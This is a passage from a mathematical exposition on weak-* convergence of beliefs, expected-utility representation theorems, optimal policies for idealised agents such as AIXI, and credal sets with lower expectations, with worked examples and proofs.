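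That largest symbol is the indicator of B, the event that a 1 occurs at some time. Let μ_n be the belief that the symbols are independent and each is 1 with probability 1/n. Under every μ_n, B has probability 1, because the probability that the first T symbols are all 0, (1 − 1/n)^T, tends to 0 as T grows. But for a fixed T, this probability tends to 1 as n grows. For T = 10 it is about 0.349 when n = 10, 0.904 when n = 100 and 0.990 when n = 1000. The beliefs μ_n therefore converge to the belief that all symbols are 0, under which B has probability 0.

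The set B is open, and its boundary is the single history 000…. If the limit belief gives that history probability q, the limits of μ_n(B) must lie between 1 − q and 1. The fair-coin measure has q = 0, so if beliefs converge to it, the probabilities they give B converge to 1. An event is open exactly when every history in it has a finite prefix that guarantees the event. The probability of an open event can drop in the limit but cannot rise. An event is closed exactly when every history outside it has a finite prefix that rules the event out, and its probability can rise in the limit but cannot drop.

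The same holds for some quantities that are not events. Let g be the number of 1s in a history, which may be infinite, and g_T the number up to time T. Each g_T is continuous and g_T ≤ g, so lim inf μ_n(g) ≥ μ(g_T) for every T. As T grows, μ(g_T) increases to μ(g), so lim inf μ_n(g) ≥ μ(g). *Convergence in Distribution*, a chapter of course notes from the University of Washington, uses this argument for every function that is bounded below and the increasing limit of bounded continuous functions.

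For the event "infinitely many 1s occur", the theorem gives no useful bound. No finite prefix determines whether the event occurs, so its interior is empty and its boundary is the whole space. Suppose that under the nth belief, the first n symbols are fair coin tosses and all later symbols are 0. These beliefs converge to the fair-coin measure as n grows. The event has probability 0 under each of them but probability 1 under the limit. If all later symbols are 1 instead, the limit is the same, but the event has probability 1 under every belief in the sequence.

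### Two meanings of "weak"

Tausk's lecture notes and Merkle's *Topics in weak convergence of probability measures* (2000) connect what probabilists call weak convergence with the weak-* topology of functional analysis.

Weak convergence, as functional analysts define it, requires convergence under every norm-continuous linear functional on M(X). These functionals include ν ↦ ν(A) for every Borel set A, so the probability of every event must converge.

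For sequences of beliefs, that requirement is also sufficient. Given μ and μ_1, μ_2, …, let m = ½μ + ¼μ_1 + ⅛μ_2 + …. If m(A) = 0, then A has probability 0 under each of these beliefs, so they all have densities with respect to m. On the measures with such densities, every norm-continuous linear functional has the form ν ↦ ν(h) for some bounded Borel function h. Functions with finitely many values approximate h uniformly, and the expectation of each is a finite linear combination of probabilities of events. So if μ_n(A) → μ(A) for every event A, then μ_n(h) → μ(h).

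The two sequences with the uniform measure as their limit separate the three kinds of convergence:

| What must converge | Name in functional analysis | Name in probability | Grid measures | Densities 1 + sin(2πnx) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The expectation of each continuous function | weak-* | weak | yes | yes |
| The probability of each event | weak | setwise | no | yes |
| The probabilities of all events, uniformly | norm | total variation | no | no |

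On an infinite compact metric space X, the compactness of P(X) does not carry over to setwise convergence. If points x_n ≠ x converge to x, then δ_x is the only possible limit of the point masses δ_{x_n}. But {x} has probability 0 under every δ_{x_n} and 1 under δ_x, so no subsequence converges setwise.

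## 1937 to 2011: why a belief can be defined by expected utilities

By the Riesz–Markov theorem, the expectations of continuous functions determine a belief. Two lines of work explain why one might also define a belief by these expectations. Bruno de Finetti showed that the prices at which a person would trade bets are expectations if they are consistent. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a person whose choices between lotteries are consistent maximises an expected utility. If those choices are also preserved under weak-* limits, the utility function is continuous.

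### Expectation as the primitive notion

In a 1937 essay, de Finetti defined a person's probabilities by the bets they would accept. His later treatise starts from general bets. Let f be a bet that pays f(x) if the outcome is x. The person's prevision of f, written P(f), is the price at which they would buy or sell f, in any amount. The stakes should be small, so that money is a fair measure of gain and loss. The previsions are coherent if no finite combination of such trades costs the person at least some fixed positive amount whatever the outcome.

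Coherent previsions are linear. Suppose P(f + g) < P(f) + P(g). An opponent can sell the person f and g separately and buy back f + g. The payoffs cancel, so the opponent keeps the difference in price. If the inequality goes the other way, the opponent reverses the trades. Similar trades show that P(af) = aP(f) and P(1) = 1. If f ≥ 0 but P(f) < 0, the person would pay |P(f)| to give f away, and so lose at least that much. Coherent previsions on C(X) therefore form a positive, normalised linear functional.

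Conversely, every positive, normalised linear functional L gives coherent prices. A combination of trades at these prices has the net payoff

g = a_1(f_1 − L(f_1)) + … + a_n(f_n − L(f_n)),

with a_i negative for sales. By linearity L(g) = 0. If g were at most −ε everywhere, L(g) would be at most −ε.

Riesz's 1910 test for a partial list of expected values is then a test for sure losses. Suppose again that the outcome x lies in [0,1] and a person values x at 0.3 and x² at 0.05. An opponent buys x² from them for 0.05 and sells them 0.6 units of x for 0.18. The person's net payoff is 0.6x − x² − 0.13 = −0.04 − (x − 0.3)², so they lose at least 0.04 at every outcome.

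On a compact space, coherent prices for the continuous bets come from exactly one countably additive probability measure. De Finetti did not accept countable additivity as a requirement of coherence, and coherent prices that also cover discontinuous bets need not be countably additive. For example, the rule that assigns each convergent sequence its limit extends to a positive linear functional on all bounded sequences. Applying such an extension to the payoffs f(0.9), f(0.99), f(0.999), … of each bounded f on [0,1] gives coherent prices. These prices give every continuous f the value f(1), just as the point mass at 1 does, but they give the event {1} probability 0. They are not countably additive, because each of the points 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, … has probability 0 while the set of all these points has probability 1.

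Peter Whittle's textbook *Probability via Expectation* also takes expectation as primitive, but adds an axiom that excludes this example. Besides linearity, positivity and normalisation, Whittle requires that if f_n increases to f, the expectations of the f_n converge to that of f. This is essentially Daniell's condition, which holds automatically, by Dini's theorem, when X is compact and the functions are continuous. Starting from expectations is also useful when a measure is hard to write down directly. For example, Cedeño-Pérez and colleagues obtain the Wiener measure, the distribution of Brownian motion, by applying the Riesz–Markov–Kakutani theorem to a functional.

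### Preferences and continuous utilities

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem of 1944 concerns lotteries, which are probability measures over outcomes whose probabilities the person knows. Write μ ≽ ν if the person finds μ at least as good as ν, μ ~ ν if each is at least as good as the other, and μ ≻ ν if μ ≽ ν but not ν ≽ μ. Let X be a compact metric space, and consider the following axioms for preferences on P(X):

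- Order: any two lotteries are comparable, and if μ ≽ ν and ν ≽ ρ, then μ ≽ ρ.
- Independence: for 0 < a < 1 and any ρ, μ ≽ ν exactly when aμ + (1 − a)ρ ≽ aν + (1 − a)ρ.
- Closedness: if μ_n → μ and ν_n → ν in the weak-* topology, and μ_n ≽ ν_n for every n, then μ ≽ ν.

Independence says that a common chance of ρ should not affect the comparison. Closedness is the continuity assumption. Jean-Michel Grandmont proved in 1972 a theorem whose compact case is:

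> A preference on P(X) satisfies these axioms exactly when there is a function u in C(X) such that μ ≽ ν if and only if μ(u) ≥ ν(u). The function u is unique up to adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number.

If u is continuous, the axioms follow directly because the map μ ↦ μ(u) is weak-* continuous and preserves mixtures. Proving the converse takes a few steps.

There is a best lottery. For each lottery μ, the lotteries at least as good as μ form a closed set. Any finite number of these sets have a common member, the best of the corresponding μ's. Since P(X) is compact, all the sets have a common member β, which is a best lottery. The same argument, with preferences reversed, gives a worst lottery ω. If β ~ ω, the person is indifferent between all lotteries, and any constant u represents these preferences. The remaining case is β ≻ ω.

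For t in [0,1], let m_t = tβ + (1 − t)ω. The lottery m_t gets better as t increases. If 0 < s ≤ 1, then m_s ≻ ω by independence. For t < s, the lottery m_t is m_s with some of its probability moved to ω, so m_s ≻ m_t, again by independence.

Every lottery μ is equivalent to exactly one m_t. The values of t with m_t ≽ μ form a closed set that contains 1, and those with μ ≽ m_t form a closed set that contains 0. Together these sets cover [0,1], and an interval is not the union of two disjoint, non-empty closed sets, so some t lies in both. This t is unique because different values of t give lotteries that are not equivalent. We write U(μ) for it. Then μ ≽ ν exactly when U(μ) ≥ U(ν).

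U respects mixtures. If μ ~ m_s and ν ~ m_t, two applications of independence give

aμ + (1 − a)ν ~ am_s + (1 − a)m_t,

and the right side is m_r with r = as + (1 − a)t.

U is also weak-* continuous, because the set where U ≥ t consists of the lotteries at least as good as m_t, the set where U ≤ t consists of the lotteries at most as good as m_t, and both sets are closed. Let u(x) = U(δ_x). Since U is weak-* continuous and respects mixtures, and finite mixtures of point masses are dense in P(X), u is continuous and U(μ) = μ(u) for every μ.

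For uniqueness, let v be another continuous function that represents the preference. Since δ_x is equivalent to u(x)β + (1 − u(x))ω,

v(x) = ω(v) + (β(v) − ω(v))u(x).

Suppose the outcomes are amounts of money in [0,1] and a person has utility u(x) = √x. This person is indifferent between 0.25 for certain and an even chance of 0 or 1, since both have expected utility ½. The uniform lottery has expected utility 2/3, the same as 4/9 for certain, so its certainty equivalent is 4/9, which is less than its mean of ½. If u is continuous on an interval, every lottery has a certainty equivalent, by the intermediate value theorem.

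Grandmont's own proof, which covers lotteries on separable metric spaces, relies more on general theorems. According to *A Note on the Continuity of Expected Utility Functions* (Hosoya, 2023), Gérard Debreu's theorem on ordered topological spaces gives a continuous U, a theorem of Israel Herstein and John Milnor makes U linear, and the theorem that the weak-* dual of M(X) is C(X) then gives u.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed a weaker condition than closedness. Their continuity condition concerns only the mixtures of two given lotteries. If μ ≻ ν ≻ ρ, the weights t for which (1 − t)μ + tρ is at least as good as ν form a closed set, and so do the weights for which it is at most as good. Uyanik and Khan (2021), in *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory*, warn that economists use the word "continuous" for many such conditions. For lotteries with finitely many outcomes, von Neumann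 and Morgenstern's condition gives a utility function but does not guarantee that it is continuous. For example, suppose the outcomes lie in [0,1] and a person cares only about the probability of the outcome 1. Their preferences satisfy the condition, with u equal to the indicator of {1}. They are indifferent between 0 and each of 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, …, but prefer the limit, 1, to 0.

For general lotteries, the weaker continuity condition does not even guarantee a utility function. Suppose someone prefers lotteries with a higher total probability on atoms, the single points that have positive probability. This preference satisfies the order and independence axioms and the weaker continuity condition. But this total is not the expectation of any function, so no utility function represents the preference.

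### Incomplete preferences

Someone may be unable to compare two lotteries. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed in 2004 that, on a compact metric space, one can drop the assumption that all lotteries are comparable and replace the single utility with a set. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, states their theorem in this form: a reflexive and transitive preference on P(X) satisfies independence and closedness exactly when there is a non-empty set 𝒰 of continuous functions such that

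μ ≽ ν if and only if μ(u) ≥ ν(u) for every u in 𝒰.

Leonetti mentions a person who is unsure of their future tastes and a decision-maker made up of several people. In both cases the preference holds only when all the utilities agree.

For example, let 𝒰 contain x and √x on [0,1], and compare a sure amount c with an even chance of 0 or 1. The gamble has expected value ½ under both utilities. If c = 0.2, the sure amount has utilities 0.2 and about 0.447, so the gamble is better. If c = 0.5, the utilities are 0.5 and about 0.707, so the sure amount is better. If c = 0.3, they are 0.3 and about 0.548, so the two options are incomparable. The same is true for every c strictly between 0.25 and 0.5.

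The proof turns preferences into a cone of signed measures, a strategy that Leonetti finds implicit in several similar theorems. Let K be the set of all signed measures a(μ − ν) with a ≥ 0 and μ ≽ ν. Independence and transitivity imply that K is convex.

Whether μ − ν lies in K determines whether μ ≽ ν. Suppose μ − ν = a(μ′ − ν′) with a > 0 and μ′ ≽ ν′. Then μ + aν′ = ν + aμ′, and dividing both sides by 1 + a gives two expressions for the same lottery. By independence, replacing μ′ with ν′ on the right cannot improve that lottery, so (μ + aν′)/(1 + a) ≽ (ν + aν′)/(1 + a). Independence then gives μ ≽ ν.

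K is also weak-* closed. By the Krein–Šmulian theorem, we only need to check convergent sequences. Let σ_n in K converge to σ. Each σ_n has total mass 0, so its positive and negative parts have equal mass c_n, and σ_n = c_n(μ_n − ν_n) for some lotteries with μ_n ≽ ν_n. The c_n are bounded because weak-* convergent sequences are bounded in total variation. By compactness, μ_n, ν_n and c_n converge along a subsequence to some μ, ν and c, and μ ≽ ν because the preference is closed. So σ = c(μ − ν) is in K.

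Let 𝒰 be the set of continuous u with σ(u) ≥ 0 for every σ in K. If μ ≽ ν, then μ(u) ≥ ν(u) for every u in 𝒰 by definition. If μ ⋡ ν, then μ − ν lies outside K, and some continuous u separates it from K. Since K is a cone, the infimum of σ(u) over K is 0 or −∞, and separation rules out −∞. Hence u is in 𝒰 and μ(u) < ν(u).

The set 𝒰 is not unique, because adding a utility such as 2x + 3√x + 1 to the set in the example does not change the preference. But any two sets that represent the same preference generate the same closed convex cone if we add the constant functions to each set.

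Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok asked whether a similar theorem holds for lotteries that each have finitely many possible outcomes, drawn from an arbitrary set with no topology. Leonetti takes convergence to mean that the expectation of every function converges, and finds that the theorem holds if the set is countable and fails if it is uncountable. It fails because, in the uncountable case, some convex cones contain the limits of all their convergent sequences but are not closed. The Krein–Šmulian theorem rules this out on M(X).

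One option can be strictly preferred to another even if some utilities in 𝒰 give both the same expectation. In the example, 0.5 for certain is strictly preferred to the gamble, but the two have the same expectation of x. *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (Evren, 2012) characterises the preferences that a compact set of continuous utilities can represent if each utility must also preserve strict preference.

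### Beliefs and policies

Suppose that at each step an agent chooses one of finitely many actions and then receives one of finitely many observations. A deterministic policy π assigns an action to every finite string of past actions and observations. An environment gives the probability of each next observation, given the past and the latest action. The policy and environment together determine a belief μ_π about the whole history. The agent ranks policies by their value V(π) = μ_π(u), where u is its utility function on histories.

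A belief affects the ranking of policies only through expected utilities, so two beliefs that give every utility function the same expectation lead to the same ranking. Continuous utilities are enough to tell any two beliefs apart, by the uniqueness part of the Riesz–Markov theorem. Suppose an observer could offer an agent with belief μ a choice between a payoff f(x), in units of utility, and a constant payoff c. The agent would choose f when μ(f) > c and the constant when μ(f) < c, so its choices for every continuous f and every c would reveal μ.

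With a continuous utility there is always a best policy. There are countably many finite strings, and the policy assigns each of them one of finitely many actions. The set of policies is therefore compact, by the same argument as for the space of histories, and policies π_n converge to π when, for each finite string, π_n eventually chooses the same action as π. The probability that a history begins with a given prefix of T steps depends only on the policy's choices at finitely many strings. Once π_n agrees with π at those strings, the two policies give the prefix the same probability. Hence μ_{π_n} → μ_π in the weak-* topology, and V(π_n) → V(π). A continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (Randomising does not help, since the value of a randomised policy is an average of the values of deterministic ones.)

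For discounted rewards, the argument also gives an error bound. Let u be the sum of 0.1 × 0.9^t × r_t over t = 1, 2, 3, …, where r_t is the reward at time t and lies between 0 and 1. The rewards after time T contribute at most 0.9^(T+1) to u, which is about 0.0046 for T = 50. An agent that knows the environment can therefore compare the finitely many plans for the first 50 steps and choose one whose value is within 0.005 of the best, however the plan continues after that.

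Several results in the theory of universal agents are versions of this argument or closely related to it. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) notes that every environment has an optimal deterministic policy if there are finitely many actions and percepts, rewards are bounded and the discount weights have a finite sum. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) also allow weights with an infinite sum, if the expected value of future rewards tends to 0 under every policy. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace AIXI's reward sum with any continuous utility. AIXI is an idealised agent that maximises its expected reward under a mixture of many possible environments.

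Some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history and then stop. One can interpret the missing probability as a chance that the agent dies. An "end" symbol that repeats forever turns a finite history into an infinite one, so finite and infinite histories together again form a compact space. Wyeth and Hutter prove that each such hypothesis corresponds to exactly one probability measure on this larger space. In their example, action 1 always gives reward 1, while action 2 ends the history with probability ½ and otherwise gives reward 2. With weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, always choosing action 1 is worth 1. Always choosing action 2 is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3. (They also consider a reading in which the missing probability stands for ignorance, which leads to sets of probability measures.)

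Total variation would not work in place of the weak-* topology, because the set of beliefs that policies can produce is not compact in total variation. Let π_T be the policy "choose action 0 before time T and action 1 from then on", and let π be "always choose action 0". The histories under π_T and π differ at time T with certainty, so μ_{π_T} and μ_π are at total variation distance 1 however large T is. The beliefs μ_{π_T} for different T are also at distance 1 from each other, so no subsequence of them converges. The expectation of every bounded Borel utility is continuous in total variation, but without compactness it need not have a maximum.

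### A problem without a best policy

Suppose an agent can press a button once. Pressing it at time n = 1, 2, 3, … gives a payoff of 1 − 1/n (0, 1/2, 2/3, …), and never pressing it gives 0. The payoffs from pressing approach 1 but never reach it, so whatever time the agent chooses, pressing one step later would be better. Randomising does not help, because an average of numbers below 1 is also below 1.

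The set of policies is still compact, but the utility is discontinuous. If 1 stands for a press and 0 for waiting, the history whose only 1 is at time n converges to the all-zero history as n grows. Its utility, 1 − 1/n, converges to 1, while the all-zero history has utility 0. An agent that always waits one more step follows the limit policy and gets the worst payoff. Wyeth and Hutter warn of the same difficulty for tail events, which no finite part of a history can determine and for which best policies are often undefined.

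When there is no best policy, we can look for a policy that is nearly best. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) defines a policy as ε-optimal if, after every finite history, its value is less than ε below the supremum. In the button problem, "wait until time 101, then press at the first opportunity" is 0.01-optimal, and a smaller ε requires a longer wait.

Discounting removes the difficulty. With discount factor 0.9, pressing at time n pays 0.9^n(1 − 1/n):

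| Time of pressing | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 0 | 0.405 | 0.486 | 0.492 | 0.472 | 0.443 |

The best time is n = 4. The payoffs now tend to 0 as n grows, and never pressing also pays 0, so the utility is continuous. For a general discount factor γ and n ≥ 2, waiting from n to n + 1 multiplies the payoff by γn²/(n² − 1), which is at least 1 exactly when n² ≤ 1/(1 − γ). The best time is 32 when γ = 0.999, with a payoff of about 0.938. The best time grows without bound as γ approaches 1.

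Continuity guarantees a best policy for a fixed utility, but an agent whose utility changes over time may not follow it. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that can stop after t delays for a reward of (t + 1)/(t + 2), and that at every step counts only the rewards of that step and the next. At the start it can have 1/2 now or 2/3 after one delay, so it waits. One step later it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again. It never stops, so it receives nothing, even though its utility at each step is continuous because it depends on only two rewards. With geometric discounting, the agent stops at a finite time.

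### Objections to continuity

Long-run average reward is a natural goal, but it is not continuous. It does not depend on any finite number of rewards, so histories that agree for the first million steps can have averages 0 and 1. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. For example, if pressing the button at time n starts an income of 1 − 1/n per step from then on, the long-run averages are the payoffs of the undiscounted button problem. With weights 0.1 × 0.9^t, the same income has the discounted value 0.9^n(1 − 1/n).

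Some discounted utilities come close to the long-run average. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* compares the long-run average with the limit of the normalised discounted value of the agent's future as the agent ages. The result depends on the effective horizon, the number of steps that carry most of the remaining weight. If this horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age and either limit exists, then both exist and are equal. The weights 1/(t(t + 1)) have this property, because from time k on they add up to 1/k, and half of that weight lies in the next k steps. An agent with these weights has a continuous utility, but late in its life the value it assigns to its future is close to the long-run average, if that average exists.

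Existence does not require full continuity. A function u is upper semicontinuous if lim sup u(x_n) ≤ u(x) whenever x_n → x, so that u may jump up in the limit but not down. Suppose u is bounded and upper semicontinuous, and let

u_k(x) = the maximum over y of u(y) − k·d(x, y).

The functions u_k are continuous and decrease to u, so the expectation of u, like the probability of a closed event, can rise in a weak-* limit but cannot drop. Some sequence of policies has values that tend to the supremum, and a subsequence of it converges to a policy π. The value of π is therefore at least the supremum, so π is a best policy.

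The indicator of a closed event is upper semicontinuous. If every accident shows up in some finite prefix of the history, then "no accident ever happens" is a closed event, and some policy maximises its probability. There may be no such policy for a goal that the agent must reach at some time. Suppose the agent can press a button only once, and pressing it at time n opens a door with probability 1 − 1/n. Then "the door opens at some time" is an open event whose probability can be arbitrarily close to 1, but no policy maximises it. *On the Continuity of Expected Utility* describes a similar trade-off for consumption plans, where a maximum exists if utility is continuous in a topology coarse enough to make the set of plans compact.

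Hosoya objects that closedness forces utility to be bounded, which excludes functions such as √x and log x that economists use on the half-line. Take u(x) = x on [0, ∞), and consider lotteries that pay 2^n with probability 2^(−n) and otherwise nothing. Each has expected utility 1, so each is better than getting 0.5 for certain. But as n grows they converge to getting 0 for certain, which is worse than 0.5, so closedness fails. Hosoya instead requires closedness only within each of a growing sequence of closed sets that together cover the outcome space. This allows unbounded continuous utilities, as long as every lottery has compact support. On a compact space every continuous function is bounded, so the problem does not arise. Boundedness may be desirable anyway for agents with very broad beliefs. Under its assumptions about such agents, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*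 (2009) proves that an unbounded utility leaves the expected utility of every policy undefined.

Continuity also excludes absolute prohibitions. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, give an example in which one event is an unacceptable risk. Any lottery that avoids the event is better than any lottery that risks it, and lotteries that risk it are ranked only by the event's probability. Suppose b is better than a, and c is the unacceptable outcome. A mixture of b and c is better than a if c has probability 0, and worse than a if c has any positive probability, so no mixture is equivalent to a. No expected utility can represent this preference, even with finitely many outcomes. Someone who believes such prohibitions are rational should therefore reject even von Neumann and Morgenstern's weaker continuity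 condition. Colaço Carr and colleagues show that best policies can still exist for this preference when histories have a fixed finite length.

Delbaen, Drapeau and Kupper (2011), in *A von Neumann–Morgenstern Representation Result without Weak Continuity Assumption*, make the more general complaint that weak-* continuity is a questionable technical assumption with no clear justification as a standard of rationality. No finite set of choices could refute it. If a bounded Borel utility explains finitely many strict preferences, then so does some continuous utility, because a continuous function can approximate the original in expectation under all the lotteries involved. The assumption has consequences only for infinite sets of options, such as the possible times for pressing the button.

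Delbaen and colleagues replace the weak continuity assumption with monotonicity, for lotteries over amounts in an interval. One lottery dominates another if every bounded, continuous, non-decreasing function has at least as large an expectation under the first as under the second. If a preference satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and always ranks a dominating lottery at least as high as the one it dominates, it ranks lotteries by the expectation of some bounded, non-decreasing utility u, which need not be continuous.

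On [0,1] there is a short proof. The axioms give a function U that represents the preference and respects mixtures. Let u(x) = U(δ_x). Every lottery dominates δ_0 and is dominated by δ_1, so U lies between u(0) and u(1). If μ and ν are at total variation distance r > 0, then μ − ν = r(α − β) for some lotteries α and β. Since U respects mixtures, U(μ) − U(ν) = r(U(α) − U(β)). This difference is at most r(u(1) − u(0)) in absolute value, so U is continuous in total variation.

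Now cut the range of u into N layers of equal height. Since u is non-decreasing, the outcomes whose utility lies in a given layer form an interval. Split μ into its parts on these intervals, and rescale each part to a lottery. Each part is a limit in total variation of lotteries on closed subintervals [s, t]. By monotonicity, U assigns each of those lotteries a value between u(s) and u(t), which are in the same layer. U and the expectation of u therefore differ by at most the height of one layer on each part, and hence on μ. This height tends to zero as N grows, so U(μ) = μ(u).

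Suppose, for example, that someone needs an amount of at least ½ and is indifferent to everything else, so that u is 1 from ½ on and 0 below. This preference is monotone but not closed, since the amounts ½ − 1/n have utility 0 and their limit has utility 1. An even chance of 0 or 1 has expected utility ½, but no certain amount does, so this lottery has no certainty equivalent. A best option still exists in any weak-* compact set of lotteries, because u is upper semicontinuous. This can fail if the person needs strictly more than ½, so that u is 0 up to and including ½ and 1 above it. For each n ≥ 2, take the lottery that gives ½ + 1/n with probability 1 − 1/n and 0 otherwise. These lotteries and their limit δ_½ form a compact set with no best member, because the expected utility 1 − 1/n increases with n, while δ_½ has expected utility 0.

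The monotonicity theorem depends on the order of the real line. Histories have no such order unless one first assigns them numbers, such as total rewards, so the theorem cannot replace continuity for general utilities on histories.

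## 1953 to 2006: sets of probabilities and nonlinear expectations

De Finetti's bettor names one price for each bet and will buy or sell at that price. Someone who knows little about the outcome may prefer to name two prices, the highest at which they would buy and the lowest at which they would sell. These prices are not linear, so no single probability measure represents them, but a set of measures can. Statisticians, economists and financial mathematicians arrived at this result largely independently.

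### Lower expectations

Let X be a compact metric space. A credal set K is a non-empty, closed, convex set of probability measures on X, and its lower expectation is the functional

h(f) = the minimum of μ(f) over μ in K.

The minimum exists because K is weak-* compact. The largest expectation of f over K, its upper expectation, is −h(−f), so h determines both.

Suppose X has two points, and K contains the beliefs that give the first point a probability p between 0.2 and 0.6. Let e_1 and e_2 be the indicators of the two points. Then h(e_1) = 0.2 and h(e_2) = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so h(e_1) + h(e_2) = 0.6. But e_1 + e_2 is the constant 1, so h(e_1 + e_2) = 1. The two results differ because the worst case is p = 0.2 for e_1 and p = 0.6 for e_2, and p cannot have both values.

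Every lower expectation has four properties:

- Monotonicity: if f ≥ g everywhere, then h(f) ≥ h(g).
- Superadditivity: h(f + g) ≥ h(f) + h(g).
- Positive homogeneity: h(tf) = t·h(f) for t ≥ 0.
- Translation: h(f + r) = h(f) + r for every constant r.

Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* interprets h(f) as the highest price at which a person would buy the bet f. In the example, the person buys e_1 at 0.2 or less, sells it at 0.6 or more, and does neither at prices in between. Buying prices of 0.7 for e_1 and 0.4 for e_2 would be a mistake, since an opponent could sell the person both bets for 1.1 and pay out 1. No p satisfies both p ≥ 0.7 and 1 − p ≥ 0.4.

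The four properties also extend a short list of prices to other bets. Someone who would buy e_1 at 0.2 and e_2 at 0.4 should be willing to pay 1.4 for the bet 3e_1 + e_2, because it equals 1 + 2e_1. Adding the prices of its parts gives only 3 × 0.2 + 0.4 = 1.

### The representation theorem

Riesz's theorem has the following nonlinear counterpart:

> Let h be a functional on C(X) that is monotone, superadditive and positively homogeneous and satisfies h(f + r) = h(f) + r for every constant r. Then h is the lower expectation of exactly one credal set.

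Homogeneity gives h(0) = 0, so h(r) = r for every constant r by translation. Since f ≤ g + ‖f − g‖, monotonicity and translation give |h(f) − h(g)| ≤ ‖f − g‖.

Let K be the set of probability measures μ with μ(g) ≥ h(g) for every g in C(X). Each of these conditions defines a closed, convex set of measures, so K is closed and convex. Every μ in K satisfies μ(f) ≥ h(f) by definition, so we still need to find, for each f in C(X), a μ in K with μ(f) = h(f).

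Define L on the multiples of f by L(tf) = t·h(f). Then L ≥ h on these multiples, with equality when t ≥ 0. For t < 0, superadditivity gives h(f) + h(−f) ≤ h(0) = 0, so h(tf) = |t|h(−f) ≤ −|t|h(f) = L(tf).

The Hahn–Banach theorem extends L to all of C(X) while keeping L ≥ h. To add one function g to a subspace V on which L is already defined, we need a number s for L(g) such that

h(v + g) − L(v) ≤ s ≤ L(w) − h(w − g) for all v and w in V.

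Such an s exists because h(v + g) + h(w − g) ≤ h(v + w) ≤ L(v + w). By homogeneity, these inequalities give L ≥ h on the larger subspace. We repeat this step for each member of a dense sequence in C(X). Since L(v) ≥ h(v) ≥ −‖v‖ for every v, |L(v)| ≤ ‖v‖, and so L extends by continuity to the rest of C(X).

The extended L is positive, because g ≥ 0 implies L(g) ≥ h(g) ≥ 0. It is normalised, because L(1) ≥ 1 and L(−1) ≥ −1 together give L(1) = 1. By the Riesz–Markov theorem, there is a probability measure μ such that L(g) = μ(g) for every g. This μ lies in K and gives f the expectation h(f).

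For uniqueness, suppose two credal sets K and K′ have the same lower expectation h, and some μ lies in K′ but not in K. By the separation theorem, there is a continuous f for which μ(f) is less than the minimum of ν(f) over ν in K, which is h(f). But μ is in K′, so μ(f) ≥ h(f), a contradiction.

Peng (2010), in *Nonlinear Expectations and Stochastic Calculus under Uncertainty*, gives the existence proof for upper expectations on much more general spaces of functions. There the Hahn–Banach theorem yields linear functionals that may be only finitely additive. Peng obtains countably additive measures by assuming that the upper expectations of f_n tend to 0 whenever the functions f_n decrease pointwise to 0. For continuous functions on a compact space, this assumption follows from Dini's theorem. *Tightness, weak compactness of nonlinear expectations and application to CLT* (2010) shows that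 on other spaces the assumption amounts to a compactness condition on the set of measures.

A set of beliefs has the same lower expectation as the smallest credal set that contains it. Suppose someone believes that the symbols of a history are independent and that each is 1 with the same unknown probability q. If all they know is that 0 < q ≤ ½, then a 1 eventually occurs with probability 1 under each of these beliefs. But as q tends to 0, the beliefs converge to certainty that every symbol is 0. This limit therefore belongs to the credal set, and it gives the event probability 0. To express confidence that a 1 will occur, they need a positive lower bound on q. If they know that q ≥ 0.1, for example, the probability of a 1 by time T is at least 1 − 0.9^T, which tends to 1 as T grows.

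Caprio and colleagues use the correspondence between credal sets and functionals to prove their fixed-point theorem for updating rules. They take functions f_1, f_2, … dense in the unit ball of C(X) and represent each credal set by the list of its upper expectations of these functions. Different credal sets have different lists, and mixing two credal sets mixes their lists in the same proportions. The lists therefore form a compact, convex set, so a standard fixed-point theorem for continuous maps on such sets applies.

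The convergence theorem of Caprio and colleagues requires an updating rule that brings credal sets closer together, and Bayes' rule is a doubtful example. They claim that repeated updating on the same evidence has a unique fixed point among beliefs with densities bounded away from 0 and ∞, if the likelihood is bounded in the same way. A constant likelihood meets this condition but leaves every belief unchanged, so every credal set is a fixed point. With two parameter values whose likelihoods are 0.6 and 0.2, each update triples the odds of the first value, so no belief that gives both values positive probability is fixed. These examples contradict the claim about Bayes' rule but not the general theorem.

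### Robust statistics and economics

By Peng's account, Peter Huber first proved the representation theorem, for finite sets, in a 1981 book on robust statistics. Robust statistics studies methods that still work when the data do not quite follow the assumed model. Suppose the model is a measure μ_0, but up to 10% of the data may come from anywhere. The credal set then consists of all mixtures 0.9μ_0 + 0.1ν, and

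h(f) = 0.9μ_0(f) + 0.1 × the minimum of f.

Let outcomes lie in [0, 1000], and let μ_0 be uniform on [0,1]. The mean is 0.5 under μ_0 but ranges from 0.45 to 100.45 over the credal set. The median ranges only from about 0.444 to 0.556, so it is a much safer summary of such data.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, derive a credal set from preferences over acts. An act assigns a lottery to each state of the world. If we replace each lottery by its expected utility, the act becomes a function f on the states. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom requires that mixing two acts with any third act never changes their ranking. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third act is constant. They also assume uncertainty aversion: if f and g are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

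To see how these axioms lead to the four properties, suppose for simplicity that utilities can take any real value, and let h(f) be the constant that the person finds as good as f. Mixing with constants preserves indifference, so

h(tf + (1 − t)r) = t·h(f) + (1 − t)r for 0 < t < 1.

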